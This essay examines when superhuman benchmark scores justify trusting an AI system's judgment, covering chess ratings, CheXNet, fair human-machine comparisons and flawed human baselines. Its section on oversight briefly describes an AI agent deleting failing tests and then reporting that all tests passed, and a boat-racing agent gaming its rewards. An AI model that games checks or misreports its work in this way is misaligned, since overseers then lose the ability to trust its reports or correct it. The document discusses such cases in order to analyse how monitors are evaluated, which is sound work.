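# When superhuman benchmark results license trust in an AI system's judgment

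## What links a benchmark score to trust in judgment?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run AI systems on benchmarks to measure what the systems can do and compare them. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, programs to repair or games to win. A score of 85% means little to someone who has not seen the questions, so researchers often give the same tasks to people as well. The human baseline is the score of a specified group of people tested under specified conditions, and a model's result is superhuman if it is above that baseline.

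Many benchmarks lack a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text, and found that 49 give a human baseline and only one mentions a time limit for the people it tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how uncertain the human score is and how the test given to people differed from the model's.

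AI systems now outscore people, often experts, on many benchmarks. Their makers and users cite these results as reasons to let the systems grade work, oversee other AI systems, diagnose patients, direct research or make decisions themselves. Whether a score can justify such uses depends on how the test relates to the job.

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue from measured results that people should drive far less once statistics show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we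 should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

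### What "superhuman" can mean

Chess offers the clearest case. Players carry Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. If D is the gap between two ratings, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

with a draw worth half a point. A serious amateur might have a rating of 1500. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, stood at 2823 in the summer of 2026, according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026). Stockfish, a free program, has a rating of about 3650. The formula gives Carlsen less than one point from a hundred games.

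The 3650 rating needs some caution because programs earn their ratings by playing other programs, so their scale may not match the human one. Ratings also vary with the pool of opponents and the rules. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 in another. Even if the 3650 were off by several hundred points, the program would still rank above every living player. Matches against people also support this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and since the last major match in 2006, programs on ordinary hardware, including phones, have been able to beat the strongest players. In chess, then, "superhuman" means better than every person, and programs this strong cost almost nothing to run.

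In radiology the word is much looser. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images. Their measure was F1, which can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of cases correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference. One of the four, however, scored 0.442. The network beat the average expert in a small group from one university, and it did not beat the best of them.

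No laboratory test confirmed which patients had pneumonia. The CheXNet team scored each reader against the labels of every other reader and averaged the results, so a high F1 meant agreement with the other readers. For the radiologists, those other readers included CheXNet. A year later, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, used a firmer standard, the majority vote of three chest specialists. They compared a successor model with nine other radiologists, three of them still in training, and found no significant difference on pneumonia. Of the 14 conditions they tested, the model did better on one and worse on three. By then, Kubota (2017), in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, had already presented the first result to the public in broader terms, telling readers of Stanford's news pages that the program outdid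 "expert radiologists working alone".

Time and money matter too. The 2018 model labelled its 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average, so even a tie could be valuable to a hospital short of staff. An AI system can also be much more expensive than the people it beats. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which paid online workers average about 64%, but it cost around $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. "Superhuman" could describe Stockfish, CheXNet or o3 equally well unless the claim includes who was beaten, under what conditions and at what price.

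### Performance and competence

A benchmark score measures performance, which is how well a system meets a task's standard of success under given conditions. People who hope to rely on the system elsewhere care about its competence, the underlying capacity to meet that standard when nothing irrelevant interferes. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to separate what speakers know of their language from the slips they make in using it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines and uses it to argue for "species-fair" comparisons, in which irrelevant conditions neither help nor hinder humans or machines.

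Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without having learned the subject, and another who knows the subject but panics and fails.

Machines can resemble both students. A program that had memorised a large table of sums would get every sum in the table right but could not add two numbers from outside it. A reasoning model may fail a hard problem when limited to a short chain of working but solve it when allowed a longer one. Nerves and limits on working are both auxiliary factors, things outside the tested capacity that change the score. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting their successes but taking their failures at face value. They argue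 that further facts can overturn what either kind of result suggests.

Which factors count as irrelevant depends on what the tester wants to know. A tight time limit can hide a doctor's knowledge of anatomy, but speed is part of the skill needed for emergency triage. Competence also has to show in performance to be useful. A surgeon who knows an operation thoroughly but freezes in the theatre does not help the patient. Trust in a system's judgment therefore requires both a real capacity behind the score and good reason to expect the system to use that capacity in the setting where it will work.

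### Judgments that oversee AI

Some decisions that people consider handing to AI are about AI itself. An oversight-relevant judgment is one that somebody uses to check, grade, monitor, approve or direct AI systems or their work. For example, one model may grade a proof written by a model in training, and the grade then shapes what the second model learns. A monitoring model may read the transcript of an AI agent's work on a company's software for signs of deception, such as a report that every test passed when the agent had deleted the failing ones. A laboratory that can run only one of six proposed safety experiments this month may ask a model to choose.

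These jobs differ from most exams. The grader must spot a flaw in someone else's reasoning rather than produce its own proof. The agent may have written its transcript to mislead its reader. The laboratory will never see the results of the five experiments it did not run, so it may not find out that it chose badly.

In any of these cases, a person can treat the model's answer as advice. Delegation goes further, because the model's judgment settles the matter and no person decides it independently. People often delegate out of deference, which means giving another's judgment precedence over one's own. Philosophers disagree about when deference is rational.

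### Four steps from score to delegation

An argument that runs from a superhuman result to delegation has to make four inferences:

1. The comparison is sound.
2. The score reflects competence.
3. The competence covers the delegated task.
4. The model will apply it there with tolerable errors.

The argument is that performance on a test shows a general capacity, and that a system with this capacity will also perform well elsewhere. For example, a hospital's managers might read the 2017 headline and want a model with CheXNet's score to decide which emergency patients have pneumonia, with no doctor reviewing the result.

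The comparison with radiologists may be the only weak point. Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists could see the patient's history or a side view of the chest, and Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view and that radiologists read less well without the history. The radiologists therefore had to work without information they would normally use, whereas the researchers had built the network for single frontal images. If everything else holds, the hospital has a capable model but no proof that it is better than the staff. The model could still be good enough for a clinic with no radiologist, but the clinic's case for trusting it would not depend on its beating experts.

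Suppose the comparison was fair but the model learned the wrong thing. Portable scanners serve patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department, and pneumonia may be more common among them. A network that recognised the scanner's traces in the image could score well while learning little about lungs. The hospital would be right that the job needs skill at reading X-rays, but wrong to think that the model has it. Deena Mousa's 2025 survey of the field, Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a pneumonia model that did substantially worse at a second hospital than at the one where it trained, and reports drops of up to 20 percentage points when researchers test tools on other hospitals' data. We would expect such a drop from a model that relied on features specific to its training hospital. But a model with a real, narrower skill might also do worse on unfamiliar equipment,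 so we can't tell from the drop alone which inference failed.

A model can also read X-rays superbly and still be the wrong judge of pneumonia, because doctors diagnose the disease from several kinds of information, of which the X-ray is one. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner made this point about CheXNet, as Practical Patient Care reported. He did not blame the paper, which claimed only to detect pneumonia on X-rays. The wider claim came from a tweet by one of its authors and from journalists who repeated it. Skill at reading X-rays is even weaker evidence that a model can do a radiologist's whole job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

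A system with the right competence can still make errors that the hospital cannot tolerate. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages because they leave bright streaks in the image. Programs that play the board game Go better than any professional have lost to odd tactics that an amateur could counter. Such failures may barely affect an average score if the conditions that trigger them are rare in the test. The score also may not show which kind of error a system tends to make. F1 gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, but in an emergency department a missed case may lead to a death and a false alarm to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in the harm they do.

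Narrowing the job until it resembles the test is one way to make this last inference safer. US regulators allow IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, to work without a physician reading the image, but only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease. The program must also reject poor-quality photographs and refer those patients to a specialist.

The two middle inferences seem unnecessary for jobs that can be sampled directly, provided that somebody has decided how many errors are tolerable. If testers draw their cases at random from the job itself, count every error, and the job then stays the same, the error rate is good evidence whatever goes on inside the machine. The self-driving car argument relies on this kind of evidence, since its accident statistics come from the roads where the cars will drive. Chess ratings have the same advantage because the test and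 the task are the same game. Most benchmarks, however, draw their cases from somewhere other than the job, and direct sampling is hard when the job is oversight. Investigators can count crashes, but a deception that a monitor misses may leave no trace. Developers who want to know the monitor's error rate therefore have to plant deceptions themselves and judge how closely these resemble the ones a capable system would attempt.

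## What makes a comparison between humans and machines fair?

Long before AI researchers, psychologists who study infants and animals had to separate what a creature knows from what a test lets it show. The idea of a species-fair comparison comes from their work and began with a puzzle about language.

### From grammar to infants and apes

Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance covers more than slips of the tongue. Firestone points out that listeners easily follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" but may get lost when a sentence nests several such clauses. They know the grammar but run out of working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin fails because they don't know the language.

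Babies pose the same problem. They drop their favourite toys and seem not to expect them to fall, which might mean that they know nothing about gravity or that they can't control their hands. Psychologists avoided this problem by measuring where infants look. They staged puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. Infants less than five months old stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

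Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English sounds. In the 1970s, researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never learned the rules for combining signs into complex sentences. Since signing doesn't require speech, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

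### Three ways to level the conditions

Firestone wants researchers to treat machines as they treat infants and chimpanzees. He proposes three principles and supports each with an experiment on networks that recognise images.

One way to make a comparison fair is to give machines the limits that humans have. A network receives the exact value of every pixel in a picture, whereas a person looks at a screen through an eye that blurs much of the scene. This difference matters when interpreting "adversarial examples", pictures with small changes, often invisible to people, that can make a network label a daisy as a jaguar. Some researchers took these as proof that networks and people process images in very different ways, but some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that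 still misled them. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who glimpsed the altered picture called it a dog. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes this line of evidence as still controversial. The short glimpse also handicapped the people, so the experiment does not show that they would make the same mistake with time to look.

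Researchers can also give people the same constraints as machines. Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". A person would describe grey bars and swirls, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone made people pick from labels too, showing them each pattern with the network's label and one or more others from the list. People chose the network's label more often than chance. Buckner compares the patterns to inkblots. People can see that an inkblot looks like a duck without thinking it is one, but nobody had trained the networks to distinguish what a pattern looks like from what it is.

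Identical conditions are sometimes unfair. Experimenters who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rats and money to human adults, because money means nothing to a rat. Firestone's third principle is to align tasks in this way, even if the materials then differ. Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph almost perfectly until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when they nearly always fail. Networks got worse gradually, which suggested that only people rely on discrete features, such as an aeroplane's cockpit and wheel. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the networks instead, the networks showed the same sudden drop, although they still needed different patches from people and so were using different features.

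Someone could abuse these principles by blaming every machine failure on some untested obstacle. To prevent this, a researcher has to name the obstacle and show that the machine fails less without it. If the machine still fails without the plausible obstacles, it probably lacks the capacity.

### A difference that survived

Firestone's example of such a failure is judging whether two shapes are the same. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), Kim, Ricci and Serre tested convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on same/different problems. People needed six examples to learn one problem, while the best network was still at chance after a million.

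No obvious obstacle explained the gap. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limits would not help them. Both had the same two answers to choose from. The drawings did not seem to favour humans, and even ducklings and insects can learn similar tasks. The scoring was flawed because researchers had measured people and machines differently on these drawings. According to *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019), the human study counted how many people reached seven correct answers in a row, while the machine studies reported the share of images classified correctly. But the gap between six examples and a million is too large for this difference to explain. Firestone concluded that these networks, like Nim, lacked the competence, though he allowed that another test might reveal it.

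The networks had not learned the same-different relation, but they could. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that some transformers, a newer network design, learned the relation and applied it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, retested the designs that had failed. After ordinary training on ten kinds of shape, the networks did no better than chance on almost all of them. The researchers then used the same data with a method called meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a network can adapt to each task after a few examples, whereas ordinary training looks for one set of connection strengths that works across all the tasks. The deepest network reached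 about 95% accuracy on most kinds of shape it had not seen in training, although it did worse on three.

Kim, Ricci and Serre wrote of a "fundamental inability" in this class of network. Their test was fair to the networks they had trained, but it could not show what the same design would do after different training. Similarly, a high score describes one particular trained model, and its successor may not do as well.

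### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases, one of which they call auxiliary oversight. It is the habit of taking language models' failures at face value, ignoring the auxiliary factors that can make a capable model fail.

A model can fail a test of an ability it has because the test also demands something else. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can read those probabilities directly or ask the model in words which continuation is better, but the question in words also requires the model to report on its own knowledge. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models and found that reading the probabilities directly generally did as well or better.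 A wrong answer to the question in words therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammar.

Too little computation can cause failures even in a model that does not write out its working. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that was asked what was "too big" when someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to buy larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Competing processes inside a model can also cause failures. Small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general method while memorised answers continue to disrupt their results, until further training removes those answers.

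The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, discounts a model's successes by assuming that a model that solves a problem differently from a person does not really have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a method should be judged by whether it works generally. A network could add by a procedure that no human uses and still be good at addition. Resemblance to people may be useful evidence for a psychologist who wants a model of the human mind, but it is unnecessary for someone who only needs correct sums.

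### Two disputes about language models

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red," the verb "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong verb forms. Without "near the cabinets", the models made few errors on the inner verb. With those three words added, they did worse than chance when the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as they are here. In an earlier experiment in Italian, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), people did better than chance, although they also made more errors on the longer sentences.

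However, the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Lampinen made the comparison more equal by giving a larger model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test. Chinchilla then beat the people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that people, despite their training, were close to chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

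The examples probably contributed to Chinchilla's success. Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, but so is GPT-3, which had failed to beat chance on the hard sentences without examples. It is harder to say whether the examples revealed an ability or taught one. The same doubt applies to the people, who had also practised, so the original result gives no good reason to credit only people with the ability.

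Whether language models can reason by analogy has been harder to settle. If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm". In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter puzzle like this one. Critics suspected that the model was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), tried the puzzles with a made-up alphabet, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rearranged between two and twenty letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. People remained accurate on simple puzzles while the models' scores fell sharply, but both did badly on complex puzzles, even with the normal alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell argued that a system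 with a general ability to reason by analogy should not do so much worse when only the letters change.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new puzzles also tested counting. To solve them, a model has to locate letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models were poor at that. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. It then did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without code.

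Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of counting. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, which could have helped as much as the code. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could usually name the next and previous letters in the made-up alphabets. That makes trouble with the list a less convincing explanation for mistakes on the simple puzzles, though we can't infer much from this about puzzles that skip letters.

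Results from newer models weaken much of this argument. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five recent models on the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, solved 99% of the puzzles that used adjacent letters and 97% of those that skipped a letter. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 59% and 30%. A language model can therefore solve these puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet, although the study used only one such alphabet and six kinds of change. The earlier human score on the letter-skipping puzzles was 51.5%, so GPT-5.4's result is superhuman in the sense that it beat that group of people.

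### The picture of the human

Critics who compare machines with people can misjudge human abilities. Buckner calls one such error anthropofabulation, which is defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how well humans meet that definition. He draws the warning from research on apes. Some experiments tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and sceptics overlooked how much the children's surroundings helped them.

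Buckner makes a similar complaint about the claim that networks need far more examples than people do. He suggests that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which common sense might count as one example, could fairly count as tens of thousands. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. One is plainly too low, though he admits that nobody has an agreed way to count, and thousands of nearly identical views of one toy may teach less than thousands of different pictures.

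Buckner also answers the complaint that networks chase rewards in absurd ways. One program learned to steer a boat in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. But human players of Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues for a small boost to their scores, and we blame the game's design for that rather than conclude that the players lack intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such behaviour proves that machines don't really learn, though an employer who has to rely on the program would still want to know that it behaves this way.

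### When the machine wins

Firestone, Buckner, and Millière and Rathkopf mostly wanted to stop researchers from reading too much into machines' failures. Now that machines often win, the same caution should apply to humans' failures. When a model beats humans, readers should ask what might have held the humans back.

The 51.5% human score on the letter puzzles came from 97 people recruited online, who each received $3 for six puzzles and took no more than ten minutes. The one worked example they saw beforehand did not use the scrambled alphabet. They met each kind of change only once, so they had little chance to improve, and Lampinen's analysis of the grammar data suggests that early attempts can be especially poor. They would probably have done better with an hour, a practice session and a bonus for each right answer, but nobody has measured by how much. Long and colleagues did not test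 any people themselves and treat the old score only as a point of reference.

*H-ARC* (2024), a study of human scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, warns that its averages might change if the researchers paid only for correct answers, increased the time pressure or recruited from a broader population. The answer format can matter too. Letter puzzles have no single correct solution, so someone who reasoned well could lose the point. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors followed a different but valid rule.

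People may be tested without resources they normally use, as the radiologists compared with CheXNet were tested without patients' histories. In video games, the machine may see the whole map at all times and react faster than any human could. People may also have less reason to try. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers to medical questions were rated higher than doctors' answers, but the doctors had been replying to strangers on Reddit.

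These questions matter more for some conclusions than for others. People's scores don't affect the conclusion that GPT-5.4 can solve letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. But the claim that it reasons by analogy better than people do requires a comparison with people who had a proper chance to show their ability. If those people still did worse with time, practice and a reason to try, the claim would be much stronger, just as using sign language strengthened the conclusion about Nim.

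### Fair for science, fair for delegation

So far, a fair comparison has meant one that removes whatever hides a capacity. That is right for a scientist who wants to know whether people and machines share a competence. Someone deciding whether a person or a machine should do a job needs a test that includes the obstacles and aids the job will have. For example, a car buyer comparing drivers with an automatic braking system would want the result to reflect the machine's faster reactions.

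Adversarial images can produce different results on the two tests. When Elsayed and colleagues gave networks a simulated retina, the networks' mistakes became easier for people to understand. Buckner argues that some of the labels may not be mistakes. He cites experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary photographs well, which suggests that they had learned real regularities that people miss. By the scientist's test, this makes machine vision look less alien and perhaps more capable. But a self-driving car need not have a simulated retina, and a sticker on a stop sign can make it read the sign as a speed limit. The people in the car may not realise that anything is wrong until too late. Buckner accepts that this remains a practical threat. Even if the network's reading were based on a real regularity, a safety engineer would still have to keep the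 car from driving through the junction.

Hu and Levy's work gives some support to the view that only deployed performance matters, since hidden knowledge helps nobody. A model might assign the right probabilities to sentences and still give the wrong answer when a teacher asks it to mark an essay. The teacher can't mark with the probabilities, and may not even have access to them. OpenAI restricted access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. A scientist can treat the demand to report a judgment in words as an auxiliary factor, but the teacher needs the model to meet that demand.

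The objection is right about what we ultimately care about, but it is a poor guide to what we should test, because users can often change the conditions in which a system works. GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the easier letter puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 99% at its high setting, which took about two seconds longer per puzzle. A buyer who tested the model only at the low setting might reject it when changing that setting would have been enough. The convolutional networks that could not tell same from different, however, needed new training. A buyer who knows whether a system lacks a competence or merely fails to show it can tell which kind of remedy to try.

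Competence also matters when the work changes, because memorised answers, like the table of sums, fail on unfamiliar cases. *Just aware enough* (2026) discusses Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, which is close to competence but explicitly excludes success by coincidence, and so rules out memorised answers. A capability in this sense gives us some reason to expect success in untested cases. We therefore need evidence about competence to predict the performance we care about, unless the job stays the same and we can sample it directly.

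A fair test of whether to delegate work to a model would give each side what it will have on the job. The people would have their usual tools, time and colleagues, and the model would have the instructions, software and computing budget that its users intend to give it. The cases would come from the job, including the awkward ones. The two sides need not be held to the same standard, and Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people.

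The test should also include every arrangement that the employer could choose, such as combining a person's judgments with the machine's. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) compared people with a machine at recognising faces, and most of the people scored below the machine. But combining the machine's judgments with one person's gave more accurate results than the machine alone, even for some people who were substantially worse than the machine. Relying on the machine alone was better only when the person's skill was below a critical level. An employer who saw only the separate scores might let the machine decide alone and lose that extra accuracy.

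## How sound are the human scores that models beat?

Even a fair test produces a poor baseline if researchers measure human performance carelessly. Many claims that machines had overtaken people at understanding language relied on SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks from 2019. Its public ranking included a human score, which had fallen to eighth place by 2023. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores had come from.

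The best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks. On seven of the ten, however, people had answered only some of the questions that the systems answered. Their pay also varied widely, as five of the tasks show:

| Task | What it asks | Best system | People | Questions people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 92.4 | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
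| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 96.0 | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 | $17 |
| ReCoRD | Reading that needs common sense | 96.4 | 91.7 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a paragraph are right? | 89.6 | 81.8 | all 166 | not stated |
| WiC | Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 77.7 | 80.0 | 300 of 1,400 | not stated |

The scoring rules also differed. The human score for WiC is the average of individual scores. For BoolQ, five workers answered each question and the majority's answer counted, which can raise a score a lot. If five people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 90% of the time. People tend to stumble over the same questions, so the gain on BoolQ was probably smaller. The BoolQ workers had also practised on 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the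 real questions. Voting and screening both favoured the people, so the system that scored 92.4 was compared with the majority vote of a selected panel.

### A lead of 3.4 points

The BoolQ result is still weak evidence that the system was better. The people got 89% of 100 randomly chosen questions right, but another 100 questions might have given 85% or 93%. For a score p on n random questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

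margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.89 and n = 100, the margin is 0.061, or about 6 points. The best system answered all 3,245 questions, so its margin is less than 1 point. It led by 3.4 points, but allowing for both margins, people could have been anywhere from about 3 points better than the system to about 10 points worse. If people had answered around 350 questions, a 3.4-point lead would have just exceeded the combined margin.

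On ReCoRD, where people answered all 10,000 questions, luck of this kind can't explain the system's 4.7-point lead. But the workers earned $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap. The formula doesn't account for that possibility, and more questions wouldn't have ruled it out. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability in the systems of the time, and that nobody had shown people to be better either.

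### What newer benchmarks report

Those systems are long obsolete, but human baselines are still often missing, and not only from benchmarks that use images. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About a third had a human baseline (the published tallies list 146 with one and 305 without, slightly more entries than papers). A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need a human baseline. But only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest would have to work out the margins of error themselves.

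A human score may depend heavily on details that the paper reporting it leaves out. *HumanVQA* asked people 960 questions about images under four conditions. When people glimpsed an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81%. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

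The same study could not reproduce some published baselines. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but the study's participants reached only 61% in the easiest condition, even with two answers to choose from. They could not enlarge the image, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. A model that scored 80% on V\* would be far below the published human score but far above the study's.

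*STREAM (ChemBio)* would make such differences visible. For each human baseline, it asks developers to report how many people they tested, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also state the time and resources participants had and the reward for doing well. If there is no baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a score that a panel of biosecurity experts would find worrying. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

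The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by disclosing a weak baseline, such as scores from three tired students who had ten minutes. In safety tests, if the experts do badly because they lacked time or motivation, a model that beats them looks more dangerous than it is.

Benchmark makers can also change the human score by choosing which questions to keep. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of problems meant to be easy for people, four people attempted each of 315 candidate problems and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers dropped every problem that fewer than three of the four had solved, and after further selection kept 136. This selection alone raised the human score to 90.8%. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower, because some problems will have been kept thanks to lucky answers. The selection makes sense for finding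 simple problems on which models fail, but 90.8% is a poor estimate of how people do on problems of this kind in general.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, compares models only with players who succeeded. According to *VISTA* (2026), its makers tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it. Because this leaves out players who gave up, matching the baseline may be much harder than matching a typical player.

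### Whom should a model have to beat?

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose replacing such improvised groups with a standard one. They would test AI systems on ten broad mental abilities, including memory, reasoning and social understanding, and give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The people would have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. The system's score on each ability would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

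This would give "human level" a definite meaning, but that meaning would suit general claims better than decisions about particular jobs. A representative sample of a thousand adults would probably include no radiologists, so a system could read X-rays better than 99% of the sample and still be worse than every radiologist in the country. Burnell and colleagues accept that their tests can't replace trials of a system on the work it will do.

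A more ambitious proposal uses the whole world as the comparison group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population, p, that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Level 5 means one person in 100,000. This is meant to place people and machines on the same scale for each ability, so that a score no longer depends on who took a particular test.

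Since nobody has tested the world's population, the researchers must estimate p. They start with questions and results from existing tests, such as PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in many countries, and UK Biobank, a large study of British adults. A language model first rates how much each question demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. A language model then predicts the worldwide share of correct answers from the question, the share of test-takers who got it right, and descriptions of those test-takers and of humanity as a whole. If 40% of pupils solved a problem and the model predicted 20% for the world, the problem would be at level 0.7 with a base of 10. The researchers then adjust the base for each ability so that the levels are comparable.

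To check the predictions, Romero and colleagues had the language model estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order of difficulty. This is good evidence for modest extrapolations, such as from one group of pupils to all the pupils who took the test. It is weaker evidence about adults who left school at ten and have never taken such a test. The highest levels are also hard to verify, since even a sample of 10,000 people would usually contain nobody who could answer a level 5 question. And if language models' estimates of what people can do are biased, that bias will enter the scale that researchers use to compare language models with people.

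### When the model is better than the answer key

Testing a better sample of people doesn't correct errors in a benchmark's answer key. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key lists the answer as "true", so anyone who answered correctly from the passage was marked wrong.

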